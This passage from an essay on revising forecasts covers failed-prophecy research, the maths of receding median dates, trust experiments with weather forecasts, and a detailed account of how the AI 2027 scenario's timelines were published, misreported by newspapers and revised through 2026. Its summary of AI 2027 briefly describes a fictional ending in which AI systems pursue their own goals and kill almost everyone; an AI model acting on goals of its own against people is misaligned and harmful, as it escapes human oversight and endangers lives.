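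The failure damaged the method more than the institution. The forecast had relied on the idea that a section of a fault breaks repeatedly in much the same way and at fairly regular intervals. That idea lost support, and California's 2013 statewide forecast no longer relied on the assumption that each section breaks separately. The USGS remained the main source of earthquake forecasts and gives the public probabilities over periods such as thirty years. This doesn't show that the public forgave the miss, because Californians had no other source of official forecasts. The agency also had a record of decades of other work, which a small forecasting group would lack.

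### Believers after a failed date

People sometimes claim that a failed date makes a forecaster's followers believe more strongly. They usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, who with their assistants secretly joined a small group led by Dorothy Martin. Martin lived near Chicago and said that beings from other planets had warned her of a great flood on December 21, 1954. Believers expected a flying saucer to rescue them. When neither arrived, Martin announced that the group's faith had saved the world. According to the book, members who had avoided publicity then began calling newspapers and looking for converts.

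Festinger and his colleagues explained this with *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. Some members had given up jobs or possessions for the prophecy, which made it painful to admit they had been wrong. Persuading others would make the belief seem more reasonable. The psychologists thought this reaction required the support of fellow believers, and reported that followers who had waited alone mostly lost their faith.

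*Prophecy Fails Again* (Hardyck and Braden, 1962) describes a second group, more than a hundred members of a church who spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear attack. They came out with their faith intact but, unlike the first group, made little effort to convert anyone.

The original case has since drawn much stronger criticism. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the book's main claims were false and that its authors knew this. According to Kelly, the group had been seeking converts well before the date, and after it passed, Martin recanted and her followers soon drifted apart. He also writes that the observers interfered in the group, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the climactic events.

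Even if Kelly is only partly right, the book is no longer good evidence that failed dates strengthen belief. The group was small and included several researchers who were pretending to believe, so its behavior could never have shown much about ordinary believers. Kelly's account does not show that failed dates always end belief either, because Martin went on claiming for decades, under another name, to receive messages from space. Both accounts also concern people who had rearranged their lives around a date, but most newspaper readers have staked nothing on a forecast of AGI and can simply lose interest.

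### How far this reaches forecasts made years ahead

A player in the salting game saw 120 forecasts and their outcomes in one session, while someone who follows AGI forecasts may see two or three predicted years pass in a decade. Weather users can therefore learn from experience, at least in principle, how reliable a forecaster is. People who follow forecasts of a technology's arrival have to base their trust on the forecaster's reputation, their own sense of what is plausible and whatever they read about the first miss.

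LeClerc tested part of this difference with another game, in which students advised farmers on whether to plant a drought-resistant crop. Half of them learned after each choice whether a drought had come, and the other half only at the end. Some saw a probability of drought and others a plain yes-or-no forecast. Probabilities led to better decisions whether or not students learned the outcome after each choice, but had no reliable effect on trust in either case. (He lists 351 students, removes 75 and analyses 176, which does not add up.) The better decisions are mildly encouraging for forecasters of distant events, since people can use a probability without waiting for feedback. The trust result suggests that the higher trust in the salting game may not carry over to such forecasts. But the students made 46 choices in a single sitting, which is very different from waiting ten years for one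 outcome.

A missed date for a technology also matters for longer than a false tornado warning. Once a tornado warning expires, the danger has passed and people feel relieved. But if 2029 ends without the bridge, people who treat the miss as a false alarm may stop listening just as the event becomes more likely. Parkfield residents lived with a missed earthquake prediction for almost twelve years before the earthquake came.

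Research on tornado warnings found that people can't estimate the share of false warnings in their own county, even though they hear the sirens themselves. They may be even less able to keep an accurate record of which AI forecaster named which year, and with what probability. One widely reported miss could then harm the reputation of forecasters who never named that year. This is a guess, since the tornado studies looked at a single official source and not at several competing ones.

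None of these experiments tested how people react when the predicted date for a new technology passes and the technology has not arrived. A laboratory version would be easy to run, but participants would learn the outcome within the hour, without the long wait that makes such forecasts unusual. It would be better to ask people before a well-known predicted date what they think the forecaster said, then return to them after that year ends to see whether they are still willing to use the forecaster's next date.

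## Changing the date as time passes

The bridge engineer's median date was early August 2030. If 2029 ends with the bridge still closed, she should name a later date, even if she has learned nothing else about the project. Her table gave a 40% probability to the first three years, which have now passed. Half of the remaining 60% lies in 2030 and 2031, so her new median is the end of 2031.

A *revision* is a change to a forecast, published before the event happens. This revision moves her date almost seventeen months later, but anyone with her original table could have calculated the new date in 2026. Readers who see only the two dates may think she was wrong the first time and is now making excuses.

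### Why a sound date keeps moving

A year without the event removes probability only from the early end of the distribution, so the median moves later unless new evidence for an earlier date offsets the shift. How far it moves depends on the *hazard*, the chance that an event that has not happened yet will happen in the next year.

The simplest case is a constant hazard. Someone who rolls a die until a six appears has a slightly better than even chance of finishing within four rolls. After four or forty rolls without a six, the median is still four rolls away. Likewise, if a technology has a constant 16% chance of arriving each year, its median arrival date stays about four years away until it arrives.

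The engineer's hazard rises from 6% in 2027 to 28% in 2030 because an unfinished bridge usually gets closer to completion. Her median date therefore moves later by less than a year for each year the bridge remains unfinished. It was 3.6 years away when she made the forecast, and at the end of 2029 it is two years away.

With the lognormal distribution used earlier (median 4 years, σ = 1), the hazard rises for the first few years and then slowly falls. The table shows how the median changes as time passes without the event happening, if the forecaster keeps the same distribution.

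| Years without the event | Chance, at the start, of waiting this long | Median, counted from the start | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 76% | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 4 | 50% | 7.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 8 | 24% | 12.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 12 | 14% | 17.8 years | 5.8 years |

After four empty years, the median is almost as far away as it was at the start. After eight, it is further away.

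A falling hazard makes sense when the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is. Suppose she thinks a problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 30% chance of a solution each year, or hard, with a 5% chance. Her median is about 4.5 years away. Researchers would solve an easy problem within four years 76% of the time, but a hard one only 19% of the time. If four years pass without a solution, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 77%, and her median is then almost nine more years away. She could have worked out in the first year that such a wait would change her forecast by this much.

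The chance of "never" also grows. The engineer originally gave "later or never" 8%. If the bridge is still closed at the end of 2031, the same table implies 27%, and two years after that it implies 62%. More than half the probability is then in the last row, so she can no longer read a median from the table.

### Telling sound revisions from bad ones

Both good and bad forecasters will publish receding dates, so the dates alone can't tell them apart. The probability that the event will happen by a fixed date is more useful. In 2026 the engineer gave a 40% chance that the bridge would open by the end of 2029 and a 70% chance that it would open by the end of 2031. At the end of 2029, the probability of opening by the end of 2031 will be 100% if the bridge is already open and 50% if it is still closed. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome was in 2026, is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6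 × 50%, which is the original 70%.

If a forecaster updates by Bayes' rule, the probability she holds today must equal the average of the probabilities she might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each one is. If she expects to be at 50% next year whatever happens, she should be at 50% now. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

A forecast can follow the rule even if an outsider can guess the direction of its next revision, although people sometimes summarise the rule as forbidding this. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will win an election only if he avoids a gaffe for three weeks. His chance of winning starts at one in eight and doubles with each week he survives, but a gaffe reduces it to zero. Every revision is upward until he makes a gaffe, and the risk of that fall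 balances the rises. The forecast for a technology that may arrive any day moves the opposite way, with frequent small cuts and one large jump to 100% if it arrives. An outsider can therefore guess that the next revision will probably be a cut, but he shouldn't be able to predict whether revisions will go up or down on average, with the jumps included.

This matters for any forecast that is still open, because nobody has seen the jump yet. The fair comparison is between the new forecast and what the old one implied for this situation. If the engineer says 50% at the end of 2029, she has only accounted for the passing of time. If she says 35%, she has also lowered her estimate by 15 points for some other reason, such as a strike. One such cut is normal. But if her critics can correctly predict year after year that her new forecast will be lower than her previous table implied, she keeps failing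 to allow for something they can see.

Augenblick and Rabin add a test of how much a forecaster changes her mind. Take each change in the probability, square it, and add up the squares until the question is settled. For a sound forecaster who starts at probability *p*, the expected total is

*p* × (1 − *p*)

The engineer gave a 40% chance that the bridge would open by the end of 2029, so her expected total is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. If she updates once a year and learns only whether the bridge has opened, there are four possible totals.

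| Outcome | Her chance of it | Her successive probabilities | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens in 2027 | 6% | 40%, 100% | 0.36 |
| Opens in 2028 | 14% | 40%, 36%, 100% | 0.41 |
| Opens in 2029 | 20% | 40%, 36%, 25%, 100% | 0.58 |
| Still closed at the end of 2029 | 60% | 40%, 36%, 25%, 0% | 0.08 |

Weighted by their chances, the four totals average 0.24. More news along the way would change the individual totals but not the average.

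The test detects excessive movement better than it detects stubbornness. For a question that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a sound forecaster has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 2.07, no matter how the news arrives. Reaching that total takes more than eight swings between 25% and 75%. There is no similar lower limit for a single question, because a sound forecaster can reach the end by many tiny steps, as in the example of the surviving politician. Augenblick and Rabin suggest judging a forecaster by her average only when the data have a total movement of at least 3, which means about thirteen settled questions like the one about the bridge.

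They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these people's forecasts moved 20% more than they should have, and those who changed their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the expected amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

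Forecasts may move too much because people treat weak evidence as strong. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. When a forecast is spread over many years, the first few years without the event are weak evidence. If the bridge hasn't opened by the end of 2027, the engineer's probability of an opening by the end of 2031 should fall only from 70% to 68%. If people treat these years like other weak signals, they will lower the probability further, and then react too little to strong evidence, such as the contractor going bankrupt. This is a guess, because none of the research involved waiting years for a single event.

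### "Fusion is always thirty years away"

People have long joked that fusion power is always decades away. Forecasters whose date never gets closer deserve this mockery more if they gave the early years of their forecast a high probability.

A physicist might think fusion power has a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year. Her median is thirty years away, and she can honestly repeat "thirty years" for as long as fusion doesn't arrive. Her probability for any fixed date still falls. At the start she gives a 75% chance of fusion within sixty years, but if it hasn't arrived after thirty, she gives a 50% chance of it arriving by the same deadline. She passes the first test, because fusion had a real chance of arriving in each of those years, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Even sixty years without fusion would not be strong evidence against her forecast, since she gave that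 outcome a 25% chance.

Her colleague thinks that engineers must first build three experimental reactors, one after another, and that each will take about ten years. He also says "thirty years", and he gives an 80% chance of fusion within forty. Ten years later he says "thirty years" again. His median is now forty years after his first forecast, so the chance he gives of fusion by then has fallen from 80% to 50%. The passing of time can't explain this fall. He never thought fusion could arrive in the first ten years, so there was no chance of a jump to 100% to balance it. Something must have gone wrong with the first reactor or with his estimate of it. Any forecaster might have to make one such revision. But if he says "thirty years" again after twenty years and after thirty, outsiders will have learned to predict his revisions, and he will have failed the test.

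The joke fits the colleague better than the physicist, and forecasts for most large engineering programmes resemble his more than hers. But the joke combines remarks made by different people in different decades. A scientist who names a date thirty years ahead is not revising the forecast of a predecessor who did the same a generation earlier. Because each made only one forecast, neither can fail a test of revisions.

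The second test is not very informative about the physicist. She starts with a 50% probability that fusion will arrive within thirty years, so her expected total is 0.25. If fusion doesn't arrive, her thirty small yearly cuts contribute only about 0.01 to that total. This doesn't necessarily mean she is stubborn, because most of the expected movement comes from the half of cases in which fusion does arrive. The test would be more useful for someone who switched between "ten years" and "fifty years" with each press release.

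Judging whether a forecaster's revisions are sound requires probabilities, and the joke contains only dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that a sound forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values, even one that swings wildly, because nobody can tell whether a change is large without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. Their proof concerns means, but medians present the same difficulty. A move from 2050 to 2060 is small if the forecaster's 80% interval covers a century, but enormous if it covers five years.

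### What a revision does to trust

Forecasters worry that changing a forecast will make them look incompetent. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, compared how changing a forecast and getting it wrong each damage trust. Students in three experiments advised schools whether to close for snow. In each round they saw forecasts on Monday and Tuesday for Wednesday's snowfall, and recommended closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost 2 points if they recommended closing, and 6 if they recommended staying open and heavy snow fell. They then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

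In half of the main rounds, Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's, usually by two inches. In half of these rounds, whether or not the forecast had changed, the snowfall differed from Tuesday's forecast by two inches. The researchers could therefore compare a forecast that changed and was right with one that stayed the same and was wrong.

| Experiment | Students analysed | Trust lost when Tuesday's forecast was wrong | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust in a forecast that changed and was right | Trust in a forecast that stayed the same and was wrong |
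|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 363 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 3.25 | 2.96 |
| Second | 162 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 3.29 | 3.10 |
| Third | 158 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 3.21 | 3.11 |

Errors reduced trust more than changes did in all three experiments. In standardised units, the loss from error was 0.79, 0.69 and 0.79, and the loss from a change was 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61. The third experiment is the fairest comparison because it was the only one in which every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice. The two losses were also closest in that experiment, and the changed forecast's small advantage over the steady one could be due to chance. The evidence supports updating, but a revision seems to reduce trust a good deal more when the new advice is the opposite of what people had planned to do.

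The students used the revisions sensibly. When they estimated the snowfall themselves, they gave Tuesday's forecast at least six times as much weight as Monday's. In the first experiment, they also expected a slightly wider range of outcomes after a change. Their distrust didn't seem to grow with repeated inconsistency. Each fictional forecasting company was either consistent or inconsistent throughout six rounds, and trust in the inconsistent ones hardly ever declined from round to round.

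Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, repeated the task with more realistic forecasts. They analysed responses from 398 students, who each saw 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a snowstorm in the eastern United States in February 2017. Half of the students also saw the chance of six inches or more of snow. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. Each inch of difference between the two forecasts lowered those odds by about 7%, although the researchers had expected such differences to reduce trust.

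They suggest several reasons for the surprising result. Most revisions raised the forecast, and in 72% of those cases the actual snowfall was higher still, so the revision had brought the forecast closer to the outcome. Only 31% of the changes crossed the six-inch threshold. A change may also have warned students that the forecast was uncertain, which would make a later error less surprising. These explanations are hard to separate in natural data, and I wouldn't conclude from one experiment that revisions generally increase trust.

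Adding probabilities reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 20%, and an inch of error then raised those odds by 13% instead of 17%. Students who saw the probabilities also made better decisions about closing the schools. Probabilities had made no difference in the first of the earlier experiments, but the ones shown there were badly calibrated. Heavy snow had fallen half the time whether the forecast probability was 30% or 60%.

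Technology forecasts are harder to revise than these. People know that a forecast issued the day before a storm is better than one issued two days before, so they have a good reason to accept the change. When a forecaster moves AGI from 2028 to 2031, the event is no closer than it was and the new date is not obviously more reliable than the old one. Readers also have to judge the revision without knowing the outcome. The students also rated their trust before they knew the outcome, and at that stage a change lowered it by only 0.17 to 0.39 in standardised units. That is mildly reassuring, although they had waited only a few seconds for the new forecast and would see the snowfall a few seconds later.

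### When readers see a trend

Revising an interval may change how people see the forecaster. In two experiments reported in *Trusting an uncertain forecaster*, Løhre, Teigen and Hohle told people about a fictional climate scientist who had published one interval in 2001 and another in 2014. In the first experiment, people trusted the scientist more when the second interval was narrower, and they expected the next one to be narrower again. In the second, people again took narrowing as a sign of progress but did not trust the scientist more for it. Widening the interval by lowering its bottom end reduced trust, while raising its top end did not, perhaps because people took a higher maximum as a warning of greater danger. The difference between these two effects fell just short of statistical significance.

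A preference for narrowing intervals would be unfair to people who forecast dates. In the lognormal example, the 80% interval widens from 13 years at the start to 16 years after four empty years, although the forecaster's model is the same. At the end of 2029, the late end of the engineer's 80% interval falls in the "later or never" row, so she can no longer give a year for it. Both forecasters would be right to publish the wider interval, but some readers might take it as a sign that the forecasters know less than before. We can't infer the strength of this effect from the climate experiments, because a later date for a technology usually suggests less urgency, whereas a higher maximum for warming suggests more.

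People also expect revisions to continue in the same direction. In five studies of forecasts about climate change, landslides and earthquakes, people who saw a probability rise expected it to rise again, and those who saw it fall expected it to fall further (Hohle and Teigen, 2015, *Forecasting forecasts*). Two forecasts were enough for people to see a trend. The effect persisted when people thought about the forecast more carefully (Hohle and Teigen, 2019, *When probabilities change*).

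For the probability of an event by a fixed date, this expectation is a mistake if the forecaster is sound, apart from the steady effect of time passing. For a median date, it is partly right. Someone who sees the engineer move her median from August 2030 to the end of 2031 and expects another delay will be correct if the bridge stays closed, because her table then gives a median of September 2033. But they would be wrong to conclude that the date will keep moving back for ever. At the end of 2029, she still thinks there is an 87% chance that the bridge will open within five years.

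Readers may expect a forecaster to change her date again and still accept the latest one as the best available. Hohle and Teigen asked what the experts would say next, whereas Burgeno and Joslyn asked what would happen. In Burgeno and Joslyn's first snow experiment, only about one student in ten predicted a snowfall beyond Tuesday's forecast in the direction of the change, and in the third even fewer did.

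### The temptation to hold the date

If people prefer steady forecasts, a forecaster who cares about her reputation has a reason to leave an old date unchanged. *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (Burgeno, 2022) reports that weather forecasters are often reluctant to publish an update that contradicts an earlier forecast, and that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration treats consistency as good practice.

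She gives the example of a windstorm that forecasters expected in western Washington on Saturday, October 15, 2016. They issued the first warning on Wednesday. By late Friday, the chance of extreme winds was falling, but they did not immediately downgrade the public forecast. The storm shrank and moved further out to sea, and the forecasters faced local and national criticism for exaggerating. They had avoided a visible change to the forecast, but the snow experiments suggest that an error usually damages trust more than a change does.

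Burgeno also discusses the World Health Organization's early advice on COVID-19. In January 2020 it suggested that face masks were of limited use to the general public, and in April it still did not recommend them, despite growing evidence that they might help. Part of the aim was to save masks for health workers. She argues that this left the organization open to later criticism as both inconsistent and inaccurate. The case involves trust in an institution's motives, but her experiments measured only students' trust in the forecasts. They may therefore understate the damage when people suspect that an institution kept or changed its message for convenience.

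A forecaster who keeps a predicted date steady suffers in the same way, but more slowly. If the engineer is still repeating "early August 2030" at the end of 2029, she is presenting an opening by then as an even chance, when the probability in her own table is now one in six. She might move the date only halfway, to April 2031, to make the change look smaller. But the chance of an opening by then is about one in three, so she will have to move the date again soon even if she hears no news. Readers who expect another delay will then be right because she put off part of the revision. Meanwhile, the ferry owner, who trusted the date because it hardly moved, may sell his boats too early.

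## How AI 2027 was published, misread and revised

Kokotajlo has changed his forecast for AGI many times. According to AI Futures Project's history of his forecasts, his median was about 2070 in 2018, about 2050 in early 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 by the end of 2022. In 2025 he moved it later, and in 2026 he moved it earlier again. Most people know only the 2027 date, because he and four co-authors used it in the title of AI 2027, published in April 2025.

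*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary company called OpenBrain whose AI systems learn to do its programming in early 2027. The systems then speed up AI research and pass the human level around the middle of the year. By early 2028 they reach *superintelligence*, meaning they are much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and things turn out well. In the other, the AI systems pursue goals of their own and kill almost everyone in 2030.

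### How 2027 became the year

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. He told AXRP that the story's timing was similar to Kokotajlo's median at that point. So 2027 entered the scenario as Kokotajlo's median and only later became a modal year. This partly answers the worry that the date came from adding up the most likely next steps, because the team already had a median to guide the timing when it wrote the story one period at a time.

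In February 2025, two months before AI 2027 was published, its lead author, Kokotajlo, moved his median from 2027 to 2028. His main reason was an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing, which became part of the research published with the scenario. Lifland's median by then was 2031.

Scott Alexander, the co-author who rewrote the story to make it more engaging, explained at the launch why the team kept 2027. In *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", he wrote that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and that changing it would be annoying. Other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", presumably one that runs faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities. Lifland later said on AXRP that moving the events to 2028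 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work, and that the team finished its timing forecasts late in the project.

The disclosure was harder to find on the scenario's own site, where it was in the first footnote, attached to a sentence that described the story as the authors' "best guess". The introduction called the story one of many possible futures but originally did not mention modes or medians. On November 22, 2025, almost eight months after publication, the authors added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 was their modal year and their medians were somewhat later.

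"Best guess", "modal year" and "80th percentile fast" can all describe the same story, but someone who hears "best guess" may prepare for 2027, while someone who hears "80th percentile fast" will expect things to take longer. The November note gives no probability for 2027. It calls 2027 "our modal" year, but that label did not fit every author equally well. Lifland told AXRP only that the whole team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the modal one.

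### "Officially postponed"

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that events were moving somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now "a bit longer still". When people asked, he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, had criticised the AI 2027 scenario when it came out. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he told his readers that AGI was not coming in 2027 after all. He also reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having believed the scenario.

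The year 2027 was still thirteen months away, so the forecast had not missed. Kokotajlo had changed his median for AGI from 2028 to about 2030, whereas "postponed" suggests that an event scheduled for 2027 had been moved. His modal year changed less, from 2027 at publication to 2028 in the distribution he published in early 2026.

Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. That is just about right, since a median of 2030 means slightly less than even odds of AGI by the end of 2029. But Marcus added that AGI was not coming in President Trump's second term "and never was". A few months later, Kokotajlo's distribution still included a 28% chance of AGI during that term, so the two men disagreed about the near future.

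Marcus had also argued from the start, independently of the revision, that the future had only a very small chance of going exactly as the story described. Lifland agrees that the details were unlikely. He told AXRP that the team had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals the AI systems have in the story. But Marcus thinks people took a work of fiction too seriously, while Lifland thinks a concrete story gives people something definite to dispute.

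### What the newspapers compared

The AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and in January newspapers reported a delay. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027, the scenario's year for fully autonomous coding, with a new forecast of the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the year for superintelligence. The Guardian used almost the same headline.

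The article mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that the team's timelines were longer than 2027 at publication. But its main comparison was still mistaken, because it compared the old most likely year with a new date of a different kind.

The AI Futures Project published a correction that month and described three errors:

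- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the authors had been confident about 2027.
- Those two newspapers, the Independent and the Washington Post compared the old modal year with the new model's output when every input was at its median. The Washington Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four newspapers treated the dates on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the default settings used Lifland's parameters.

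Comparing medians with medians gives a smaller delay than the seven years a newspaper reader would get by subtracting 2027 from 2034. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's about three and a half, from 2031 to January 2035. The seven-year figure mixes two milestones as well as two statistics, because the scenario's own date for superintelligence was close to the start of 2028.

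Inc ran a headline claiming that an expert had predicted AI would end humanity in 2027. In AI 2027, humanity ends in 2030, and in only one of the endings. The title probably caused the mistake, because it gives a year without saying what happens then.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Most of the two-and-a-half-year shift in Kokotajlo's median came from a change of mind, and little of it from the passage of time. If he had originally given AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the nine months after publication, its failure to arrive would have moved his median only to the date that had been his 52.5% point, probably a few weeks or months later.

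The authors also accepted some responsibility. They called the comparison of mode and median wrong "but tricky", because they had not reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's parameters. One of them later said that they had written to each publication and that only one replied, denying it had made a mistake.

### Marking the scenario's early predictions

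A scenario this detailed can be checked before its main date arrives. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with the actual ones and estimated the pace of progress on each measure relative to the scenario. In February 2026, it put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
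| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Another measure was the *time horizon* used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. On this measure, AI progress was slightly ahead of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but it was moving at only two-thirds of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

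The overall figure of 65% is an average across categories of predictions. The mean of the individual predictions is 75% and their median is 84%, though the authors consider both worse guides. In July they added that newer data suggested an overall figure of about 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, a development that takes twelve months in the scenario takes about eighteen months. The period from automated coding to superintelligence, which lasts about a year in the scenario, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

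The authors chose and graded the predictions themselves, although they published a spreadsheet so that others could check. The results for 2025 are also weak evidence about 2027, because the story's 2025 is fairly ordinary. AI products improve but remain unreliable, and someone who expected AGI in 2050 could have predicted much the same. People who expect AGI early and those who expect it late disagree mainly about how much AI will speed up AI research. The authors graded this speedup as behind their forecast, largely because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

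By August the team put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace and had found some clear misses. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they noted that China did not seem to have consolidated its AI projects, which the scenario had described for mid-2026. Their largest numerical error was in predicting public attention to AI.

### Earlier again

The forecast dates for future milestones had also started to move earlier. From 2026 the team mostly reported dates for an *Automated Coder*, meaning AI so capable that a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. All dates in this table are medians.

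| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the change in April. METR had revised its measurements, and new AI models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In a simple extrapolation, that reduction saves about 1.6 doublings, or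 a little over six months, so his impression of one model accounts for about a third of his eighteen-month change.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that used *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They assumed that the uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The wait is then

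5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)), or about 21 months

which gives May 2028. The team's full model, which allows for faster growth later on, gave earlier dates. Its versions based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave Kokotajlo similar answers, so he became slightly more confident. But he had chosen the inputs to all three himself, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

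In the same update, the team admitted that it had never been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its documents implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed that they did not. From August, every date was conditional on AI developing as fast as was technically feasible. Older medians are therefore not strictly comparable with newer ones, even for the same person and milestone.

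Past revisions also bear on whether outsiders could have predicted the next one. Kokotajlo moved his date earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, then later four times up to January 2026, and then earlier in each of the next three updates. Someone who always bet that his next change would go the same way as the last would have been right eight times out of ten. This is only weak evidence against him, because several of the changes may reflect one gradual change of mind, the milestones vary, and a proper test needs his probabilities for a fixed date.

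### One report from inside Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR's researchers had spent eleven weeks examining internal data at the AI company Anthropic and interviewing its staff. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own index of test scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. METR also tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

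Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used these figures to estimate that AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. In August, the same team had listed the speed-up from AI as one of the areas where reality was furthest behind the scenario.

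All the forecasters in the update now expected a *Superhuman AI Researcher* to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slowed AI down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters gave AGI, which the team defines as AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, between a 35% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

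Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4% even in the most aggressive distribution from the team's model. If METR's estimate is right, this was a worse failure than missing the scenario's modal year would have been. It was also in the opposite direction from the error critics had pointed out.

An estimate that seemed so unlikely also needs strong evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and a report like METR's is five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. By Bayes' rule, the report raises the chance to only 17%. The chance would reach 50% only if the report were 24 times as likely. The forecasters could reasonably start above 4%, since that figure came from a model they didn't fully trust, and they had evidence besides METR's.

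Lifland and colleagues' results depend heavily on the estimate. In one method, they kept only the simulated futures in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median arrival date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but reached no strong conclusions. They warned that they had written the post quickly and that it might contain errors.

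### The case against the new date

METR's central figure depends on choices that other analysts might make differently. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. If AI still accounted for 80% of the extra speed, an acceleration of 1.4 would mean an AI-driven speed-up of only 1.3. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers.

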